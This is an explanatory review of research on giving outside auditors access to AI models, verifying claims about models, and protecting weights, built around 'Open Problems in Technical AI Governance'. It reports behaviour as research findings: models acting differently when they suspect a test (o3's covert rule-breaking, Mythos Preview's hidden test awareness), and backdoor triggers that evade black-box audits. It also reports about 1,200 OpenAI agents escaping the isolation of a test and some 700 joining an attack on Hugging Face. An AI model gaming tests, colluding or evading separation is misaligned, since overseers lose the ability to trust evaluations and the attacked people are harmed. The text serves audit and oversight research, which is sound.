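# Model access, verification and security in "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance"

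## What is the agenda, and what did its authors' earlier study of model access find?

AI governance means steering artificial intelligence through laws, standards, treaties and companies' own rules. Much of it depends on technical abilities that are missing or incomplete. For example, a regulator can order an independent audit of an AI model, but the auditor needs a way to examine the model without being able to copy it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) gathers such problems into a research agenda for technical researchers and research funders. It defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI.

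"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" has 33 authors. Its joint first authors are Anka Reuel of Stanford University and Ben Bucknall, who worked on the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They posted it in July 2024, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in April 2025. According to a note on the first page, only Reuel and Bucknall necessarily endorse the whole paper.

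The agenda arranges 101 example research questions in a grid. One side lists targets, the parts of the AI supply chain that a rule might address: data, compute (chips and data centres), models and algorithms, and deployment. The other side lists capacities, the things people must be able to do to govern AI. Assessment means evaluating AI systems and their effects. Access means letting outsiders interact with a system and obtain information about it. Verification means checking claims, and security means protecting a system's parts from theft and tampering. The last two capacities, operationalization (turning principles and legal duties into concrete technical procedures) and ecosystem monitoring (following how the AI field and its effects change), apply to all the targets.

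The table below shows the grid cells on models and their deployment. Problems about data and compute are sometimes relevant to these cells, for instance when a check on a model relies on a special chip.

| Capacity | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Reliable and efficient evaluations of models | Effects on users and society |
| Access | Access to models for third parties | Access to records of how people use a system |
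| Verification | Checks on claims about a model's properties | Audits whose results others can verify |
| Security | Prevention of model theft; shared control of a model | Detection of attacks; models that resist tampering |

In a talk also titled *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, given the week before the paper appeared, Bucknall (2024) described three ways technical AI governance can help. It can identify where governments need to step in, inform choices between policies whose merits depend on technical details, and enhance the options by supplying tools to carry out and enforce a policy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, 2026), led by a co-author of the 2024 paper, is a narrower list of 16 open problems for models whose weights anyone can download.

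### The vocabulary of access

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A language model uses its weights to compute a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling algorithm then uses these scores, called logits, to pick the next token. An outsider with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access also shows some of the internals, and white-box access shows all of them, including the weights.

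Several of the agenda's problems involve checking something that must stay hidden, so its authors draw on tools from computer security. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that hides what it computes and can provide evidence of which code it is running. A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

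A developer can offer structured access to let outsiders use a model without possessing it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, defined this as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls have to stop the user from doing harm with the system, on purpose or by accident, and from getting around those limits by modifying the system or building a copy. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early case. Approved users sent text to the model over the internet and received text back, but they did not receive the weights.

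Shevlane argues for this arrangement on the grounds that software is both information and a tool. People can read and copy a file of weights, and with the right computer they can also run it. Withholding part of the information is a poor way to control the tool, because users end up with either too little to run it or enough to do anything they like. For example, Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but anyone determined enough could find a substitute online. A developer that lets people use a tool without giving them a copy avoids this problem and can withdraw the tool later.

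Shevlane also thought the arrangement could be used for safety research. An outside scientist could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. Shevlane considered it an interesting open question how deep such an analysis could go before it revealed enough to rebuild the model.

### The 2023 study

By 2023, companies were keeping the weights of their most capable ("frontier") models to themselves, and outside researchers could reach those models only through chat pages and APIs (interfaces through which a program sends requests to a model on the company's servers). Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to determine the minimum access safety researchers need to do their work. Robert Trager, of Oxford University, later co-wrote the agenda.

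Bucknall and Trager first divided access into five groups and 19 forms, and recorded which of these OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered through their APIs in August 2023.

| Group | Forms of access | On offer in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Automated prompting; logits and probabilities; choice of sampling algorithm | Prompting and some control of sampling from all three companies; probabilities of the five likeliest tokens from OpenAI |
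| Fine-tuning | Supervised; with a custom loss function; with reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning of OpenAI's base GPT-3 models |
| Inspecting | Parameters; activations and attention; gradients; embeddings and residual stream; custom computations on any of these | None |
| Modifying | Parameters; activations and attention; embeddings and residual stream; custom changes to any of these | None |
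| Background information | Training data; training snapshots; model families; details such as size and architecture | Model families from OpenAI and Anthropic |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and a loss function is the measure of error that training reduces. Parameters are another name for the weights. Activations and attention patterns are intermediate results that a model computes for a particular input, and gradients are the changes that a training step would make to the weights. The embeddings and residual stream carry information from one layer of the model to the next. A researcher who can modify these can, for example, set part of a model to zero and see how its behaviour changes. A model family is a set of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. Outsiders could get five of the 19 forms of access from at least one of the companies, and the other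 14 from none of them.

To see which kinds of model access researchers had used, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety. In 32 of them, the researchers used their own organisation's models. Another 22 papers used open-source models, six used an API and six used a mixture. Of the 37 company papers, 26 relied on in-house models, compared with one of the 18 university papers.

The type of access used also varied with the kind of research. None of the 19 papers on alignment, which here means bringing a model's behaviour into line with its users' preferences, used an API. Almost three-quarters involved fine-tuning, which the APIs of the time barely allowed. Five of the six papers that relied on an API alone were evaluations, meaning tests of a model's abilities and safety. Most evaluations needed only prompts and answers. Inspecting and modifying were most common in interpretability,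 the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings.

Twelve researchers gave reasons for these patterns in interviews. Eight worked mainly at universities, and seven of those eight said that access determined which projects they pursued. One interviewee's lab had chosen other projects to avoid the limits on access. Another interviewee wanted to compare two fine-tuning methods, but OpenAI's API offered only one. Researchers could not switch to open-source models if what they studied appeared only in the largest systems. One interviewee wanted to study how a model keeps track of variables, such as when it is told that X stands for sunflowers and then discusses X. The interviewee found that GPT-4 had little trouble with this but that the open models at the time struggled.

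Eight interviewees complained about missing information. Some did not know what kind of fine-tuning OpenAI's API performed, and one said a company had replaced the model behind an API halfway through an analysis. Bucknall and Trager also cite a writer who had attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the writer that the developer had not used that method on the model, so the explanations no longer held.

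Interpretability research required the most access to models, and one interviewee said, "You'd need everything." But the interviewees agreed that the field was at a very early stage, and two doubted that anyone would know what to do with the internals of a large model. In 2023, the case for opening frontier models to this research therefore depended mostly on methods that did not exist yet.

Bucknall and Trager proposed that companies build a "research API" for outside scientists. Users would know which model they were using, roughly how large it was, and something about its training data and fine-tuning. They could view logits, change the sampling algorithm, compare models within a family, and at least do supervised fine-tuning. Old versions would remain available after new releases so that others could reproduce results. Only more trusted users would get the more sensitive features, perhaps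 under confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's own research could judge applications case by case.

Bucknall and Trager left inspecting and modifying off this list because the methods were new and the internals were sensitive, because someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can work out its approximate weights without much difficulty. The choice is understandable, but it means the research API would have helped the field that needed the deepest access least.

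The study drew its sample from papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, and from papers that cited them, which must partly explain the large share of in-house work. The search ended in April 2023, before most of today's evaluation methods existed. Only seven of the papers concerned robustness, the ability of a model to withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs, and none of the 12 interviewees gave it as their field, so there is little evidence for the study's conclusions about it. Counting the access used in published papers also misses the projects that researchers had to abandon. The study's evidence on those comes from the 12 interviews, which lasted about half an hour each.

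### From the study to the agenda

Reuel and Bucknall cite the study in section 4.3.1 of the agenda, which covers third-party access to models. Two of the study's findings lead directly to the problems in that section. The first is that researchers' needs varied greatly with their work, so someone has to establish what depth of access each kind of evaluation requires. Much more evidence on this question has appeared since 2025. The second is that model internals, which matter most to interpretability, could not be safely exposed through the research API, so someone has to find a way for outsiders to examine them without being given the model. Bucknall and Trager had already pointed to technical methods that might allow this, and the agenda's sections on verification and security discuss secure enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation at length.

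One objection to an agenda of technical problems is that the hard questions of AI governance are political and better tools cannot settle them. For example, before a company can offer tiered access through a research API, somebody has to decide who belongs in each tier, what counts as research and how to make these decisions fairly. Bucknall and Trager concede that these are difficult normative questions. Shevlane had earlier responded to a related criticism, that structured access concentrates power in AI developers, by arguing that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, for instance by requiring developers to admit outside researchers who test a model's internals. On this view, open release lets each user do as they like with a model but gives them no say over what others do with it.

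Reuel and Bucknall accept much of the objection. They distance themselves from techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve social problems, and they do not claim that every item on their list is feasible or even desirable. Bucknall called technical work "merely one component of a comprehensive AI governance portfolio". They also expect some of the aims to conflict. Access and security are the obvious example, because every additional way into a model is another that a thief could attack.

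This modesty is a fair answer to the charge of overclaiming, but it makes the agenda less useful to the researchers and funders it is meant for. They can find 101 questions in it but must look elsewhere for evidence on which of the proposed tools would work and whether anyone would agree to use them.

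## How much access do outside auditors need, and how can it be given safely?

How much access auditors should get depends on what each level of access exposes as well as what it allows them to do. Reuel and Bucknall point out that even black-box access carries risks. An outsider can train an imitation on a model's answers and use the imitation to devise attacks that also work on the original. Customers who can fine-tune a model through an API can sometimes remove its safety training. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that the logits of a commercial model are enough to calculate its hidden dimension, the number of values it uses internally to represent each token. Developers tend to keep such details secret, but Reuel and Bucknall think it is unclear whether this leak is a practical threat.

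### Three levels of access

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. This can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code does not explain what any of these involve. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to match these phrases.

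| Level | What the evaluator can do | What it can expose | Matching phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts; read answers and the model's written reasoning; test versions without safety training or filters | Harmful abilities, if an evaluator misuses an unprotected version | Best practice |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tune the model, change how it samples, and view token probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Size and architecture; ways around the safeguards | State of the art |
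| AL3 (white-box) | Also view and change activations and gradients, fine-tune with a custom loss function, and test the filters separately | Enough to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly its weights | More innovative |

Evaluators also get more information about the model at each level, from a system prompt and a list of topics left out of the training data at AL1 to full internal test reports at AL3. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation results. Even at AL3, the weights can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works through an interface.

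The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation. In practice, access has fallen short of even the lowest level. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluators with so little time can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

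### Why black-box audits can mislead

Stephen Casper, Bucknall and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and the choice of prompts biases the result. For example, if someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, an auditor who does not know the phrase could send thousands of prompts and notice nothing. When auditors find a failure, they may infer the wrong cause from the outputs alone, which gives the developer little help in fixing it.

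A newer argument for deeper access is that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, reports results from an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Auditors with black-box access cannot run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning before the model continues.

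Reading a model's reasoning is also not enough to detect whether it suspects a test. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned the possibility of a test at a rate of only 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to receive activations by default wherever they have reason to suspect such awareness. It also wants them to have any tool that a developer uses internally to suppress that awareness.

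Apollo Research runs such evaluations, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. The o3 experiment is still good evidence that a test can understate misbehaviour, in this case by almost half. It does not establish Apollo's stronger claim that evaluators must assume test awareness is always present and always distorts black-box results. Nor does it show how well outsiders could detect deception with access to a model's activations.

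### Does more access always make a better audit?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an audit gains from deeper access, and whether more data or computing power can replace it. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to produce the audit's answer from information taken from the audited model. They varied how much of the model's internals the probe received, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters it had. They ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds and compared the scores. If shallow access with many queries scores as well as deep access with few, an auditor can use more data to make up for shallower access.

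In Goyal and colleagues' first task, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries from 4 to as many as 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate the averages accurately.

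The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Across 1,500 small classifiers, the researchers chose substitute inputs that reversed the prediction but left the model about equally confident. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of honest answers from manipulated ones. With only the yes-or-no prediction, probes stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters they had. Adding access to the logit raised the average score by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The probes therefore needed more than the prediction to beat guessing, but even with all of this access they averaged only about 0.7, a figure that includes the smallest probes and the shortest sets of queries.

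For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes after being told to lie, and the probe had to spot the lies. The benefit of access to more layers levelled off quickly. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 of a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98.

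The value of access also depended on the model. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, where the text of the replies already revealed most lies. A regulator who based an access requirement on tests of one model could easily set the wrong requirement for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model falsely denying that it knows the answer to a harmful question. With full access and the most training data, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. Two of the probes did no better than guessing when models under pressure gave answers that differed from those they gave in neutral conditions. More training data usually made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, probably because the probes became too specialised. These results weaken the case for using activations to address test awareness, because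 auditors would be looking for deception that nobody instructed and may have no good examples of it to train a probe on.

The first two tasks are weak evidence about audits of frontier models. Their classifiers take five numbers as input, have fewer than a thousand parameters each, and were trained on synthetic data. The researchers also had more than a thousand similar models with known answers for training the probes, which no auditor of a frontier model has. The tests on language models are closer to real conditions, but they cover one kind of audit on benchmark data. None of the tasks included fine-tuning, gradients or direct access to weights, so the study leaves much of AL2 and AL3 untested.

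The results show that the right depth of access depends on the question an auditor wants to answer. Charnock and colleagues judged that access, information and time mostly cannot replace one another. For manipulated answers, and on average for lies, Goyal and colleagues likewise found that data could not make up for missing access. In the fairness task, however, an auditor with many queries and a large probe gained almost nothing from access to the model's internals.

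### When both sides have something to hide

Most proposals for safer access protect the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators also need protection. If a developer learns an evaluator's test questions, the questions may end up in the training data of its next model, or the developer may tune the model to pass. The paper compares this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

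The mutual privacy problem can be defined using sets. Let M be the model owner and E the evaluator. P_M is the information the owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator requires from the owner. Likewise, P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning that each party needs something the other wants to hide.

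Suppose an evaluator wants to run a secret set of hacking questions on a secret model and inspect its activations for signs that it is failing on purpose. The activations belong to R_E because the evaluator needs them, and to P_M because they could help someone rebuild the model. The owner wants to check that the evaluator is not using the session to copy or misuse the model. If it can only do this by reading the prompts, the questions belong to both R_M and P_E. The test would reveal the questions to the owner if it ran on the owner's servers, or the model to the evaluator if it ran on the evaluator's computers.

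Evaluators already work around this problem. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. Some developers offer not to retain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this.

In the example, the owner needs assurance that the evaluator is following the rules but does not need to see the questions. A method that gave this assurance without revealing the questions would make P_E ∩ R_M empty and so resolve the conflict. "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" similarly calls for tools that are easy for the developer to set up, reveal nothing about the model to the auditor or about the audit to the developer, and do not weaken the developer's security. The table below compares the main proposals.

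| Method | Protection for the model owner | Protection for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tests through the owner's API | Weights stay on the owner's servers | Only the owner's word that it keeps no record |
| A system that runs the evaluator's code on the model | The owner approves all code first | None, because the owner reads the code |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of audit results | The model stays hidden | None in existing proposals, which let the owner see the whole audit |
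| Secure enclaves | Weights stay hidden, but the evaluator learned the architecture in an early demonstration | Test questions stay hidden |
| A trusted intermediary | Depends on the intermediary | Depends on the intermediary |

Secure enclaves come closest to protecting both sides, but the 2024 demonstration by Andrew Trask and colleagues covered only benchmark tests and required everyone involved to be online at the same time. An intermediary would need no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation.

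An audit can find less if the evaluator keeps its methods secret from the developer. After METR, an independent evaluator, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more information about the model, and that independence is worth some repeated work. This is reasonable if evaluators have a month, but much less so if they have a week.

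### Security controls and their side effects

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the risks that outside access poses to developers. The paper was written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. It draws on consultations with 39 experts to rate how much each type of access contributes to risks such as model theft, tampering and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training). The ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

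In their matrix, changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, with a high risk of tampering. Reading the internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental leaks. Sending queries is among the least risky types overall but still carries a high risk of jailbreaks. Every type of access is more dangerous when passwords are stolen or accounts stay open after an evaluation ends.

Hurel and colleagues count fine-tuning as a change to the internals, which is a problem for Charnock and colleagues, who include it in AL2 and think AL2 is unlikely to create significant security risks. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because an evaluator who fine-tunes an isolated copy cannot tamper with the model that customers use. Hurel and colleagues list such isolation among their safeguards, along with automatically expiring credentials, secure enclaves and systems that prevent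 users from exporting data.

They also recommend that developers and evaluators log and review sessions, and that developers look for patterns in the queries. These measures make theft easier to detect but can also reveal an evaluator's test questions. A company that adopted the whole list without hiding the questions would make the mutual privacy problem worse.

### An investigation on the developer's terms

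*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats investigating incidents as part of oversight, along with audits before release and monitoring during use. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test that should have kept them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then allowed outsiders to investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms.

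Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

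METR's investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had only about 285 transcripts for the first two visits. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit, and METR substantially revised its findings. METR also used about $400,000 in free computing credits, mostly because there was too much material for people to read in the time available. It relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR found errors in this analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception.

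More data and computing power helped the investigators a great deal, but did not make them independent of the company. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some decisions during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. Bucknall and colleagues had identified the underlying weakness a year earlier. Evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to work with it.

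According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require letting investigators run every model involved, recreate the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. At OpenAI, investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

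Outsiders also need old versions of a model to reproduce results in more ordinary cases, as the 2023 study argued. Reuel and Bucknall suggest that developers document when they withdraw a model and provide access to old versions on request, which may require maintaining compatible hardware and software. Outside evaluators also need to know that the version they test is the one customers receive, which is a separate verification problem.

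Keeping a model available is harder when it has just taken part in an attack, and OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to this one. Encryption still allows the model to be run later in an isolated environment. Until that happens, outsiders cannot test whether its agents would have done something worse under different circumstances. METR had wanted to investigate this question, but the agreement did not cover it.

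## How can claims about a model be verified and its weights protected from theft?

Reuel and Bucknall class checking that customers receive the audited model as verification rather than assessment. An auditor is doing an assessment when trying to work out which data a developer used for training, and verification when confirming or refuting the developer's claim that the model was trained on a particular dataset.

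Users cannot easily tell from the answers which model they are getting. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money without telling users: switching to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely, cutting the reasoning short, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. If this happens only occasionally, users will not be able to detect it from the text alone. Someone other than the provider may also be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

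### A certificate for every answer

Reuel and Bucknall outline a way for users to check that an answer came from the system that was audited. The developer loads the whole system, including the steps that process prompts and answers, into a cluster of secure enclaves. The auditor tests the system there, then asks the enclaves for a certificate that identifies what they are running. This certificate goes into a public registry. A user can request a certificate with each answer and compare it with the one in the registry. If the developer has changed any part of the system since the audit, the two will not match.

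Suppose a developer updates its system every Monday and an auditor examines it once a quarter. Even if the audit were instant, the certificate would match the version in use for only one week in 13. If the audit takes three weeks, the developer will have replaced the tested version before the auditor finishes, and users will never see a match unless the developer stops updating. Users who see a mismatch warning every day will soon ignore it.

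The mismatch also doesn't show how much has changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal co-authored by Bucknall, warns of "configuration drift". A model's weights can stay the same while the developer relaxes a filter, gives the model a new tool or sends some users to a different model. Any of these changes can make the system more dangerous, but correcting a typo in the system prompt would also invalidate the certificate. The developer could leave such settings out of the certificate, but it would then not protect users against harmful changes to them.

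Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change, and that automated monitoring should run between full audits. This seems better than treating every update alike, but somebody still has to decide which changes matter. Reuel and Bucknall leave open what a registry of model versions should record. They also expect that running everything in enclaves will cost too much for all but a few critical systems.

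### Weaknesses of secure enclaves

The certificates are only as trustworthy as the enclaves that issue them. Song points out that a user who relies on an enclave is trusting the chip maker's keys and firmware instead of the AI provider. Nvidia built an enclave into its H100 AI chip, but when the agenda appeared there was little independent evidence about how secure it was. Most enclaves on AI chips also could not protect a job spread over several chips, as large models require.

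In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment, they extracted secret keys from the enclaves of current Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia's enclave works with such a processor, so the researchers could also make an AI job falsely appear to be running under Nvidia's protection.

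Nvidia does not promise to stop attacks of this kind. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, Nvidia's H100 white paper lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope. That may be acceptable to a customer who rents chips in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears attacks by other customers. In a verifiable audit, however, the developer whose claim needs checking may own the data centre.

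Practical experience is also limited. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried H100 enclaves for evaluations with Anthropic and AISI, but Brundage and colleagues report that these trials used only small systems not in commercial use.

### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer, without relying on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each answer that the committed weights produced it. If an auditor has tested the model behind the commitment, the user can verify that the answer came from the audited model.

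These proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM (2024) needed 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 chip proves about 110 tokens per second, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), so a request of 1,024 tokens takes roughly nine seconds of chip time. FlashProve reaches this speed by handling 24 requests together, and each batch takes nearly four minutes.

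Proving still required about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary use of the model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The user must also download a proof of almost 19 MB and spend about 17 seconds checking it. Committing to a new version of the model takes only 39 minutes, so a developer could do this every week, but the auditor in the earlier example would still need three weeks to test each version.

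The table compares FlashProve with two other systems from November 2026. The times come from different chips and cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Model and proving time | Are the weights hidden? | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick: about 110 tokens per second | Yes | By default, one token per request |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B: 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | The whole answer, including random choices and where it stops |
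| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B: 450 seconds for one proof | By design, but part of the security proof is unfinished | Random samples of the computation |

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) points out that FlashProve does not check the random choices a model makes when it picks tokens. A provider could also cut an answer short, and the shortened answer would still pass. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token, but by a looser standard. Solberg built a competing system and has an interest in stressing these gaps, but they matter to a user who assumes a valid proof covers everything on the screen.

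A deeper problem is that FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs about a modified version of the model. Commercial models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the chip and with how many requests it handles at once. A proof needs exact results, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, this version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Unless the provider serves customers the whole-number version, the proof is about a slightly different model from the one that answered. Song adds that an honest provider will sometimes fail to produce a proof because the two versions disagree.

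FlashProve-Next avoids the substitute model by checking random blocks of the original computation and allowing for normal rounding. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong and the proof checks k random blocks, the chance of catching an error is 1 − (1 − σ)^k. If half the computation is wrong, ten checks would miss every error once in 1,024 attempts. Song uses 105 checks in each of three categories because a dishonest provider could generate an enormous number of proofs in private and publish one that happened to pass.

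At these settings, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, is wrong. Song argues that this is enough to catch the most likely forms of cheating, since a provider that swaps the model makes every block wrong. But the guarantee would not cover a provider that replaced 49% of the tokens in every answer. Lowering the threshold to 10% would raise the number of checks from 315 to 2,073, and proofs would require about 6.6 times as much computation.

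### Proofs about behaviour and training

Knowing which model answered is of little use without knowing how that model behaves. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a system can or cannot respond in a certain way to a whole range of inputs. Researchers have used it on neural networks that help drones avoid collisions. Reuel and Bucknall note that many of these methods become impossibly complex on the largest models, and that the verifier needs full access. The claim to be proved is also hard to state, because nobody has defined a harmful answer as precisely as a minimum distance between two aircraft.

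Proof-of-learning is a way for a developer to show that it trained a model itself, for instance after a thief has released a copy. Training involves many random choices, so a run is difficult to reconstruct from the finished weights. Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 that developers keep a record of the run, which a verifier could check by repeating parts of the training. Other researchers soon found ways to forge such records with little computation. A later scheme by Choi and colleagues counters some of the forgeries, but it requires the developer to hand over its training data, weights and code, and it can miss small amounts of harmful data.

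Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to hand over these secrets. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies them to training. For a test on 512 tokens, it reports proving times of 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights takes roughly another two minutes per billion parameters. This is fast enough for spot checks, but developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a 512-token test covers almost none of a real run.

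### What auditors would use

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | How auditors check claims | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Their own tests through an API; the company's word on most other matters | Undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment |
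| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats of some internal tests; statistical comparison of the audited and deployed models | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access; constant monitoring; cryptographic records of training | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Attestation by chips; tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

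In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Auditors would therefore need few of the agenda's cryptographic tools soon. At AAL-2, they would compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and deployed models, which can expose carelessness but may miss a company determined to deceive them. Auditors need the more elaborate tools when they cannot assume good faith, as in a treaty between rival states. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules for AI in data centres after a few years of serious effort. One of their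 schemes combines special verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have inspected. AAL-4 would also have auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering. This seems wise after TEE.fail, since evidence from the chips alone would not convince a suspicious government.

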